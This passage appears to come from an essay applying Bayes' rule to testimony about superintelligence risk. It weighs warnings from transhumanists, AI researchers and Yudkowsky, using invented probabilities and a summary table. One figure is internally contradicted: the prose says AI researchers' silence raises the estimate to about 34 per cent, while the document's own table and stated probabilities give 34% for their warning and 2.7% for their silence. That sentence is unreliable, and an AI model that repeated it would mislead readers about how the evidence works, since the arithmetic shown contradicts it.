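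### When a speaker's identity is evidence

The speaker's identity matters to a reader who can't judge the arguments and has to decide whom to trust. Bayes' rule shows how much by comparing how likely the speaker would be to give the warning if the danger were real with how likely they would be to give it if it weren't. The probabilities below are invented.

Suppose that a reader starts by thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real. Transhumanists think about superintelligence constantly, so they might warn about it with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. After hearing them, the reader should estimate the chance as:

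(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.045 ÷ 0.615, or about 7%

AI researchers are more reluctant to warn, but their silence is also evidence. Suppose they would warn with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. If they stay silent, the same calculation gives a probability of about 34 per cent that the danger is real.

| What the reader observes | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | New estimate, starting from 5% |
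|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanists warn | 0.9 | 0.6 | 7% |
| AI researchers warn | 0.5 | 0.05 | 34% |
| AI researchers stay silent | 0.5 | 0.95 | 2.7% |
| AI researchers stay silent, but incentives would have silenced nine in ten even if the danger were real | 0.9 | 0.95 | 4.7% |

In the last row, the silence is almost no evidence, because researchers would probably have been silent either way. The significance of the profession's years of silence therefore depends on how strong its incentives were, and the evidence on that is mixed.

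The claim about ideology concerns the 0.6, the probability that transhumanists would warn if there were no danger. If they are just as likely to warn without danger as with it, both figures are 0.9 and the estimate stays at 5 per cent. So even if the critics are completely right about the ideology, they have only shown that the warning is worthless as testimony. To push the estimate below 5 per cent, they would have to show that transhumanists are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is.

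The 0.6 may also be too high for some speakers. Yudkowsky strongly wanted a superintelligence in 1998, and a person with that hope has a reason not to conclude that it would kill everyone. If someone like him had a 0.9 probability of warning when the danger is real and only 0.2 when it is not, his warning would raise a 5 per cent probability of danger to about 19 per cent. The critics could reply that people who predict doom also gain followers and donations, which would raise the 0.2.

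More speakers strengthen the evidence only if they made up their minds separately. Ten independent transhumanists, each as reliable as those in the table, would together raise the estimate from 5 per cent to about 75 per cent. But ten people who read the same email list and persuaded one another are closer to one witness than to ten. The same caution applies to the hundreds of signatures on an open letter.

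These calculations apply only to testimony. Someone who can follow an argument can test its steps without knowing anything about its author. Hanson found the weak step in Yudkowsky's 1998 calculation about doublings without needing to know what Yudkowsky hoped for.

Most readers can check only part of the case for the warning. They may be able to follow Bostrom's argument about goals, but they have no way to judge how quickly a machine could redesign itself. They have to rely on other people for that premise, so it is reasonable to ask what those people want to be true.
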